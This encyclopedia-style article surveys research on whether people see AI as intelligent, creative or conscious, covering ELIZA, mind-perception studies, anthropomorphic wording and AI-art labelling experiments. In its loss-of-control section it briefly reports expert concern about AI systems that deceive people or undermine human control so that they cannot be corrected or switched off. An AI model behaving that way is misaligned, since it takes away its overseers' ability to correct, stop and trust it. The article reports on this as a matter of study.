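# Public perceptions of AI as intelligent and creative, and the fear of losing control of it

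## What people attribute to AI and what they fear

Public perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI) are the beliefs and judgments that people outside the field hold about computer systems that write, converse, draw, play games and carry out tasks. Many people say that AI thinks, and some say that it creates. Many also fear that it will escape human control. According to a common line of thought, the fear follows from these descriptions, because a machine that can think for itself will sooner or later act for itself. Psychologists and survey researchers can test whether people reason this way, but polls can't show whether an AI system will in fact escape control.

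Much of the research on these perceptions is recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025, more than half of them published in 2023 or 2024. Researchers often use "perception" and "attitude" interchangeably, but a perception is an interpretation of what AI is and does, while an attitude is a judgment for or against it. A person can perceive AI as highly intelligent and be for it, against it or neutral.

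### Intelligence and creativity

Intelligence here means doing well at tasks that take thought, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness or winning at chess. This definition leaves open whether the system has any inner life, so people who disagree about machine consciousness can still agree that a program plays chess well. In everyday speech, someone who says that a chatbot "thinks" may mean only that it gives good answers, or may mean that it is conscious.

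In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a common philosophical definition that requires only novelty and value. It requires value because a meaningless string of letters can be new without being creative. For Boden, an idea can be new in history or new only to the person who has it, as when a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting. Surprise can come from an unlikely combination, such as a politician drawn as a newt, or from an unexpected possibility within a familiar style. The deepest surprise comes from an idea that was impossible until somebody changed the existing style of thinking.

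The word "creative" can describe a person, a process or a product. A gallery visitor can therefore call a computer's picture creative and deny that the computer is creative without contradicting themselves.

Judged by performance, much of the intelligence that people attribute to AI in December 2026 is real. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer as well as producing text, have spread quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Ability has grown unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes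 leading systems at the end of 2025 that answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in an image. None of these achievements shows that a system feels or wants anything, or settles who deserves the credit. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) credited the mathematician in its headline, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), published a day earlier, credited AI.

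### Autonomy, sentience and wishes

On these definitions, something can be intelligent or creative without having a will. Autonomy means acting on one's own initiative and setting one's own goals. A satellite navigation system finds a good route to the address the driver typed in; it would be autonomous if it chose the destination itself. Sentience is the capacity to sense and to have good or bad feelings. Having a wish means wanting something, and a device can work towards a target without wanting to reach it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees, presumably without wanting the room to be that temperature.

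In ordinary usage, the ideas of autonomy and sentience overlap. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, asked 124 American adults to explain the two terms. People described autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. When another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each, they included free will and human-like intelligence in sentience, along with pain and pleasure.

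The same researchers described a fictional office assistant, Corion, to other participants. People who read that Corion had senses and moods rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who read that it had neither. In a separate experiment, people who read that Corion set its own goals rated its sentience about 30 points higher than people who read that it could not act independently. Claims that an AI system has feelings can therefore lead readers to think it also has a will of its own.

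### Agency and experience

Psychologists use the term mind perception for the degree to which people judge that something has a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each mental-capacity survey asked about one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys, including some on moral and personal judgments. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies ratings that rise and fall together, they found two dimensions of mind perception.

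Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, which covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage. People see it in a dog that yelps when someone steps on its paw. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. It covers self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought, and people see it in a neighbour who saves for two years to buy a car. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, but agency was still distinct, since respondents gave God a great deal of it and very little experience. Gray and colleagues found that desire, which the survey described as longing or hoping for things, was tied to both dimensions, somewhat more strongly to experience, so people seem to think of it as involving both feeling and planning.

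The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw in a character, the more painful they would find harming it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). These correlations are based on only thirteen characters, one of them a robot, and on volunteers who came across the survey online.

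Agency is also different from autonomy. An assistant who organises a conference exactly as the boss ordered shows a lot of agency but little autonomy.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, a paper on human-likeness in conversation, summarises earlier findings that people typically grant machines some agency but regard them as fundamentally lacking experience. Fluent conversation fits this pattern because memory, communication and thought all fall under agency. Calling an AI system intelligent is therefore largely consistent with most people's idea of a machine, whereas crediting it with feelings conflicts with it.

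### Loss of control and the fears around it

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or switch off an AI system. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, which draws on more than 100 experts, defines it more strictly: the system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. A chatbot that misbehaves until an engineer corrects it does not qualify. For loss of control to happen, a system would need both capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it where it had the access to do harm.

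Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities this would require. Five months later, in the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues called behaviour that undermines control an early warning and a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

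People often voice other worries about AI alongside the fear of losing control of it, and three are easy to confuse with that fear. The first is job loss, which can happen even when a company has perfect control of the software that replaces its translators. The second is misuse, such as fraud or blackmail, in which the system does what a criminal asks. The third is the decline of human skills. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Those doctors could still switch the system off, though their patients might receive worse care if they did.

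These categories overlap in places. A malicious person could instruct a system to resist control. A society that hands over enough of its decisions could also lose control without any system resisting, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control and treat separately from the active kind. A respondent who is "worried about AI" may have any of these in mind, which is a practical difficulty for studies of public fear.

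When people can explain their views, they distinguish between different fears about AI. The interview study *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* separates fears about human mistakes and abuses from fears about what machines themselves might do. Some interviewees worried that machines would displace human work, or dominate or assault people. Some felt uneasy about a non-human intelligence that could act independently or behave like a person.

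People can feel that unease without expecting AI to harm them. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) distinguish realistic threats to jobs, resources and safety from identity threats to human identity and distinctiveness. Losing control of a power grid to an AI system would be a realistic threat, and so would losing one's job to it. A novelist with a secure income who hates the thought of a machine writing a good novel feels an identity threat, because writing novels would no longer seem to make humans special. Creative machines could plausibly provoke this reaction even in people who don't expect a revolt.

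### From a cue to a consequence

The popular explanation of why people fear AI runs from something a machine does to something citizens do about it. It has five links:

1. A cue: the machine writes fluently, wins a game or produces a picture.
2. An attribution: someone concludes that it thinks, or that it creates.
3. An expectation: it will act for itself.
4. A fear: nobody will be able to stop it.
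5. A consequence: the person trusts the machine less, blames it when something goes wrong, or votes for restrictions.

Each of these links can fail independently. A cue may not lead people to attribute intelligence or creativity to a machine. Boden observes that many people would deny that a computer was creative even if it wrote music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. They would credit the programmer, object that the machine has no consciousness or preferences, or hold that art is communication between human beings. People may also attribute intelligence to a machine without expecting it to act on its own. A club player who loses to a chess program will grant that it plays brilliantly but will not expect it to start a game uninvited.

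*Robocalypse?*, a paper on ambivalence towards robots, proposes that as robots become more autonomous, people's positive and negative evaluations of them both grow stronger. People associate autonomous robots with a lighter workload and greater ease of use, but also with danger to their safety and to their identity as humans.

Evidence is mixed on whether fear of AI and robots leads people to oppose their development. When Pauketat and colleagues described an assistant, Corion, as autonomous, readers judged AI in general somewhat more harmful, but their support for bans on advanced AI did not measurably rise. Złotowski and colleagues found that Americans who watched a video of robots supposedly capable of disregarding human commands felt more threatened, and were more opposed to robotics research, than those who watched robots that could only obey. These results do not contradict each other,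 because one study used a written description and the other a video, and they asked about different policies. They do show that researchers cannot infer political demand from fear alone.

People can also fear software without attributing thought to it, as when a computer worm spreads faster than engineers can remove it. Expert concern about AI does not depend on sentience either. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming it is conscious or feels anything. They define deception, for instance, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

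People can also attribute human qualities to AI without fearing it, as some do with AI companions, which are chatbots that companies design for emotional conversation. Some of these services have tens of millions of users. Some users describe the exchanges as emotionally meaningful, and in a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. People who treat a program as a friend attribute a good deal to it, and this evidently does not drive them away.

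The links can also occur in a different order. Someone who already fears AI may attribute more of a mind to it because of that fear, and a film can prompt both the attribution and the fear at once. A researcher who measures the two at a single moment could find the same correlation whichever came first. This limits what much of the existing research can show. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys. Only about 12% used survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions or questions and compare the answers. Researchers need experiments of this kind to show that changing what people attribute to AI changes how much they fear it.

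## How people come to see a machine as intelligent

People rarely know what goes on inside a machine when they decide whether it thinks. They go by what they can notice, such as whether it converses, how it behaves and what other people call it. These cues can make a machine seem intelligent, but they can also suggest other human qualities, such as friendliness or feelings, which don't always go with intelligence.

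### Conversation

The best-known early example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the computer typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned the sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from those parts.

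If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the keyword "you" led to the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where each zero stands for any number of words. The template split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where the 3 stands for the third part, so the computer typed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any other words between "you" and "me", because nothing in the program represented what hating is.

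Some keywords outranked others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. The reply might then be "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the script Weizenbaum published, "computer" and "machine" ranked highest, and one possible reply to them was "Do computers worry you".

When the program found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had said earlier. In the sample dialogue, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and the computer asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had only attached a stored phrase to a stock opening, but the question looks like insight.

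Weizenbaum gave his program ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because people accept a therapist who seems to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and credited the program with whatever knowledge and reasoning its replies seemed to need. Weizenbaum reported that it was very hard to convince some users that ELIZA was not human.

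A story about Weizenbaum's secretary became more famous than ELIZA's rules. She had watched him build the program and knew that it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote is weak evidence for that, since she may have just wanted privacy. There is also reason for some caution about the published dialogue. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the ELIZA history project Eliza Archaeology, describes earlier versions in the university's archives. They indicate that Weizenbaum tidied up the text and probably drew on several conversations.

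Writers later named this reaction the ELIZA effect. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as people's tendency to see far more understanding than is warranted in words that computers string together.

ELIZA showed that people will attribute understanding to a program that has none, so the impression of being understood is poor evidence of whether a program understands. But the ELIZA effect doesn't show that people are wrong to call today's chatbots intelligent. Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA discarded almost everything users typed, whereas current language models can often draw such conclusions, for example when they work through a proof.

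The conversational format is also a design choice. *The Limits of Computation* notes that OpenAI chose a chatbot format when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and suggests that the developers were probably drawn to the format because it can create personas. *AnthroScore* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's replies frequently included variants of "I am a language model", a disclaimer that still uses the first person.

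### Treating computers as people

People can respond socially to a computer that doesn't pass for human. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University asked people to work with a computer and then rate its performance. People who entered their ratings on the same computer were more generous than people who entered them on a different one, much as people are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. Participants denied that they would be polite to a machine. Nass and colleagues summed up this and similar findings in the phrase "computers are social actors". *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites Nass's work as evidence that technical experts respond this way as well as novices.

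Pauketat and colleagues distinguish this social response, which they describe as automatic and unconscious, from anthropomorphism, which they describe as deliberately attributing human features. A user may therefore thank a chatbot without believing that anybody is there. They add that the response may develop with repeated exposure and depend on how new the technology is, so results from the 1990s may not fully apply to people who have used chatbots for years.

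Robots can also put social pressure on children. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a group of robots unanimously gave wrong answers to a simple visual task, and children aged seven to nine tended to repeat them. The children may have thought the robots knew better, or may just not have wanted to disagree with the group.

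### When people anthropomorphize

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory in 2007 to predict when people anthropomorphize. It combines one factor about knowledge with two about motives:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when something looks or acts like a person.
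- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand and predict the things around them. Someone whose printer fails at random may find it easier to say that the printer is in a bad mood than to find the fault.
- **Sociality motivation.** People want company, and those who lack it should be readier to find it in a pet, a god or a machine.

A chatbot plausibly triggers all three, since it writes in human language, its output is hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. The theory also predicts that people will anthropomorphize less when they have a good mechanical explanation. Weizenbaum expected the same, writing that once someone explains a program in plain language, the observer moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

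Some recent evidence fits his expectation. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) cites a 2025 article in which people who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and more willing to use it. That is a correlation, though, and explaining how large language models work may change people's view of them less than explaining ELIZA did. A user can learn that a model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word without learning why it gave a particular answer.

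The theory also suggests another reason why anthropomorphism and fear might rise together without either causing the other. A machine's unpredictable behaviour could make people anthropomorphize it and also frighten them directly.

### What kind of mind people see in a robot

The study by Gray and colleagues that identified agency and experience included one machine, the robot Kismet. For each capacity, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged these comparisons into a score for each character and used the correlations between the scores in the factor analysis. Citing this study, Theriault and Young (2014) write that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

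In *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner reproduce the description of Kismet they gave respondents, in which the robot "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" back through facial expressions and babbling. Some of the mind that respondents saw in Kismet may have come from this wording.

The supplement also shows how closely each capacity followed each dimension, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible fit. Self-control followed agency much more closely than experience (0.97 against 0.18), as did memory (0.91 against 0.33). Thought followed the two almost equally (0.73 for agency and 0.68 for experience), as did communication (0.74 and 0.66). People therefore largely judged that the characters that could think and communicate could also feel. This may help explain why people wonder whether a fluent chatbot has feelings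 but seldom wonder the same about a chess program. It is only a plausible explanation, because there were so few characters and most of them were human.

Researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions. Pauketat and colleagues list studies that found one, two or three, with the three-dimensional version dividing agency into thinking and planning. They also report that people credit social robots with more capacity for emotion than robots with economic roles, but with no more capacity for thought.

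### Names

What machines are called also affects how people see them. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "giant brains", and Edmund Berkeley used the phrase as a book title in 1949. The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 grant proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project at Dartmouth College.

The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of the AI industry, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. She writes that McCarthy and colleagues needed a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. She also objects that the term makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one flexible technology. This objection was stronger when one program played chess and another translated Russian,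 before a single language model could translate, write software and prove theorems.

The term "neural network" compares software to a brain. The software passes numbers through layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. People also compare brains to machines. Bender recounts that earlier writers likened the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, and that many people now treat "the brain is a computer" as fact. Someone who accepts this will easily believe that a computer is a brain.

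When a chatbot presents false information as true, people usually call it a "hallucination". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that critics object to the word because it may suggest that the system perceives things and has experiences.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics", labels that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood anything.

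In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that the names of tests can also mislead people. If researchers name a test after reading comprehension and a program beats the human score, newspapers report that computers read better than people. Mitchell noted that AI systems at the time were still far from matching the general abilities the tests were named after.

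In 2026 Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender proposed replacing much of this vocabulary. Glessmer (2026) summarises their eight categories of anthropomorphic wording and their suggestions in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*.

| Category | Typical wording | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of thinking | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
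| Emotion | struggling, caring | avoid altogether |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Acting | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Human roles | tutor, assistant | avoid as an overclaim |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

These suggestions reflect a worry about responsibility as well as accuracy. Bender and Inie argue that a sentence with the machine as its subject hides the people who built it or chose to use it. Willison (2024) quotes the journalist Zach Seward, who argued that anthropomorphizing AI implies people are its equals or even its subordinates and can do nothing about it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise argues that such terms fuel the misconception that AI systems are beyond human control.

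The disagreement is partly about what "intelligent" means. Bender and Inie don't think that performing a task flawlessly makes a system intelligent, even if people associate the task with intelligence. Someone who uses the word only to describe performance would disagree. Some humanlike wording is also useful. *AnthroScore* points out that instructions such as "Think step by step" have improved language models' results on a wide range of tasks.

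*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the more limited position that writers should not infer a mind from good performance without adequate evidence. It leaves open whether an artificial system could have some non-human kind of mind.

### Does the wording matter?

Critics of anthropomorphic language assume that it changes what readers think. Inie and colleagues tested one version of this assumption, that people trust a product more when its description makes it sound human. They invented eight pairs of similar products, such as two drones or two online health services, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. One described the product in human terms, with verbs such as "knows", "decides" or "tells", and the other did not.

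Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs of products. In every pair, one product was randomly assigned the humanlike description and the other got the plain one. Some participants chose the product they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions. On each question, participants chose the product with the humanlike description 51% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split, so the results give no clear evidence that humanlike wording increased trust.

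The wording made a difference for some products. When asked about personal trust, people preferred humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of the two studies. Words for thinking, such as "believe", seemed to help in the first study, which used them for recommendation systems and assistants. The advantage disappeared in the second study, which used similar wording for tutoring and shopping products. The products may have mattered more than the wording, and with so many comparisons, some of the differences may be due to chance. Participants' knowledge of computers made no measurable difference.

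This result counts against a strong claim that humanlike words make people trust AI. It is more credible because two of the researchers, Inie and Bender, campaign against such words. But it doesn't establish how the words affect people's beliefs about intelligence. Participants had to choose one product even if they distrusted both, and several wrote that they had picked the lesser evil. They could also trust a product more without thinking it more intelligent. The term "artificial intelligence" may itself have an effect. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated it with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems".

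Plain wording also had a drawback, since a few participants did not recognise that it described AI. In the later experiment by Hou and colleagues, humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect on people's views of AI. Neither experiment could measure any effect of hearing for years that machines think and learn.

### Metaphors for AI after ChatGPT

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" in their own words. They recruited about a thousand people a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that a chatbot seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors.

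Software grouped the metaphors by meaning, then the researchers refined the groups by hand into twenty. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Rarer ones included a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%). Another group (2%) was a lifeform that, in the researchers' words, can grow "potentially beyond human control". Participants were explaining how AI works, not what they feared, so this figure doesn't measure how common that fear was.

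To measure how humanlike each metaphor was, the researchers adapted the method from *AnthroScore*. They hid the word for AI in the sentence and used a language model to estimate how likely different pronouns were in its place:

score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

P is the probability of each pronoun. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as humanlike, while "AI is a library" scores below zero.

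The researchers measured how much warmth (seeming friendly and well-meaning) and competence (seeming capable) each metaphor implied. They started with thousands of words that earlier research had linked to high or low warmth or competence, then calculated how close in meaning each metaphor was to either end of each scale. Most metaphors implied both warmth and competence.

Over the twelve months, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and implied warmth rose by 41%, while implied competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine.

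The three measures could move in different directions because a metaphor can be humanlike without being flattering. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time, which makes it seem human but not very capable, whereas a calculator is capable but not humanlike. Across individual metaphors, being humanlike went with slightly more warmth (a correlation of 0.17) and very slightly less competence (−0.07). These weak correlations do not support the idea that people see AI as more capable the more human it seems. A survey that uses "humanlike" to mean "intelligent" could therefore report growing respect for AI's abilities when people had only grown fonder of it.

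The fall in competence doesn't necessarily mean that Americans came to see AI as less capable. The method scored their language rather than asking their opinion, and people may use different words to praise a friend than to praise a database. Some of the scores were also odd. The researchers' examples of metaphors with positive warmth include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief". Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but they are a reason to be cautious about a change of 8%. Each month's participants were different people, so the figures show a change in the population rather than in individuals.

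The metaphors people chose for AI helped to predict their trust in it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Women were more likely than men to describe AI as humanlike, yet other research finds that they trust it less, so people who see AI as humanlike do not always trust it more.

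### Consciousness

Some people go further and credit chatbots with consciousness. In 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's LaMDA system was conscious. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and about two-thirds gave it at least some chance. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate this capacity higher. Using it may have persuaded them, or people already open to the idea may have used it more.

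Even someone who merely declines to rule out consciousness would be counted as seeing "at least some chance" of it. The participants were also judging a much earlier version of ChatGPT than the one people use in 2026. More recent research suggests that the belief persists. Pauketat and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, write that many members of the public believe sentient AI already exists or will exist before 2030, whereas experts agree that it does not yet exist. They also report that people tend to see systems such as ChatGPT more as capable of doing right or wrong than as capable of being wronged. This matches the older picture of robots as having more agency than experience.

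## Whether people see AI as creative, and whether that unsettles them

People seem less willing to call AI creative than to call it intelligent. Those who deny that AI creates anything can't fear it for the popular reason, which is that they saw it create something and concluded that it has a will of its own. Its pictures and songs might still unsettle them for some other reason.

### Do people think AI can be creative?

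Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who study or build AI) whether AI can be creative or make art. Both groups generally thought it can't, but 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners.

The two groups may have meant different things by creativity. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may define it as producing new ideas, which a language model can do by recombining what it learned in training. Resentment might explain the public's answers. Nine in ten public respondents opposed letting companies train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 64% of practitioners, and someone who thinks a company took an artist's work will probably be reluctant to call the result creative.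 Lack of experience doesn't obviously explain the public's answers, since more than half of these respondents used chatbots.

The 74% describes the survey's respondents and can't be taken as an estimate for any country's population. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and SurveySwap, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. Most respondents lived in Europe, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to take part. No nationally representative poll appears to have asked the question directly. Pew Research Center has asked Americans a different question, about what AI will do to people's own creative thinking.

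Writers seem more comfortable with the idea that AI is creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in English-language books and online news up to 2022. Its use rose steeply in books from about 2017 and also increased in the news. They concede that some of these writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI used in the creative industries. It could therefore have spread even if most people reject the idea that AI is creative.

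### The same work with a different label

People may answer a question about AI in general with a principle that they don't apply to a specific picture. Psychologists therefore run labelling experiments, in which people rate the same work labelled as either human-made or AI-made. Since only the label changes, any difference in the ratings must come from what people believe about the work's maker.

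*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments of this kind with 1,708 people. PsyPost (2023) describes the first three. In one, 206 Dutch students judged two pieces of music, both made by AI. In another, 298 UK residents judged two paintings, both made by humans. In the third, 404 participants judged paintings by an AI system called AICAN. Using both human and AI work was sensible, because it meant any bias could not come from visible flaws in AI's work.

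People liked a work less when they believed AI had made it. Millet and colleagues traced this to people seeing the work as less creative and, as a result, feeling less awe. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

Millet and colleagues interpret the bias as a defence of the belief that humans are unique. They think AI art threatens this belief, and people protect it by rating the art lower. UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) used this interpretation as its headline. But the main results concern preference, creativity and awe, and they could have a simpler explanation. Anyone who believes that only humans create has to conclude that a machine's painting isn't creative, whether or not machines bother them.

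Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, measured which judgements the label affects most. They took 30 paintings from an AI art website, half of them abstract and half showing recognisable things. For each participant, a computer randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created", so a painting that one person saw as human-made was AI-made to another. The 149 people in the first study rated every painting from 1 to 5 on four qualities. All four ratings were higher under the human label, but by very different amounts:

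| Quality | Advantage of the human label (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 |
| Beauty | 0.22 |
| Profundity | 0.47 |
| Monetary worth | 0.61 |

The label barely changed how much people liked a painting. It had a much larger effect on how profound they found it and how much they thought it was worth, judgements that depend more on where a painting came from. A second study with 148 people replicated these findings and included questions about possible reasons. The label's effect on ratings of liking and beauty depended on how much of a story people could imagine in the painting and how much effort they thought had gone into it. Its effect on ratings of profundity and worth depended on how positively they felt about AI.

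People can value AI art less without fearing machines. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people preferred a picture labelled as an original to an identical one labelled as a forgery. People evidently care about how a work was made, and a painting that software produced in seconds can disappoint them for much the same reason as a forgery.

The bias also doesn't appear everywhere. It seems robust for fiction and poetry. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports a recent study in which it was very hard to remove. But in a pop music experiment described by PsyPost, listeners showed no bias against songs labelled as AI-generated. They reported more happiness, interest and awe when hearing these songs, whereas Millet and colleagues had found less awe. Perhaps listeners expect a pop song to express less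 of a person's life than a painting does, but nobody has established this.

### When nobody says who made it

In a late 2024 test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, more than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and tried to tell which ones a human had made. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The two pictures that people most often named as their favourite were both made with AI.

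In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and judged whether a human or AI had made it. Of these people, 76.6% said a human had made their favourite, while other respondents said so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The estimated gap was 22 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. It appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

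Even among people with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI-made favourite that they believed was human work.

Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the link between liking a picture and believing that a human made it. People may enjoy a picture more once they suspect that a human made it, as they do when a label tells them so. Or they may conclude that a person must have made the picture because it moves them. Something else, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, could cause both. People may also want their answers to be consistent.

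The order of the questions on the blog favoured the first explanation, since people named a favourite only after judging all the pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale raised the chance that a reader would credit a human by 11.5 percentage points, even though the AI-written poems received higher ratings overall. The result makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because readers could start to suspect who the author was while still reading.

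The people who took the picture test had chosen to do a blog quiz about AI art, so they may not be typical. But if others behave the same way, good work will do little for AI's reputation as a creator, because people will credit humans with the AI pictures they love and recognise AI mainly in the pictures they don't. A work's popularity is therefore weak evidence of what its audience thinks of AI. Wu and Holmes (2026) give the example of The Velvet Sundown, a band with over a million monthly Spotify listeners in 2025 whose songs, album art and social media presence were all AI-generated. They suggest that passing off AI art as human work may give audiences a greater sense of meaning, while depriving human creators of credit and payment.

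### The Lovelace effect

People sometimes see a machine as creative. In 2022 the media scholars Simone Natale and Leah Henrickson called this the Lovelace effect, after the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who had denied that a computing machine could originate anything. The term describes how an audience responds to a machine and leaves open whether the machine is creative. It is similar to the ELIZA effect, in which people see understanding in a program's replies.

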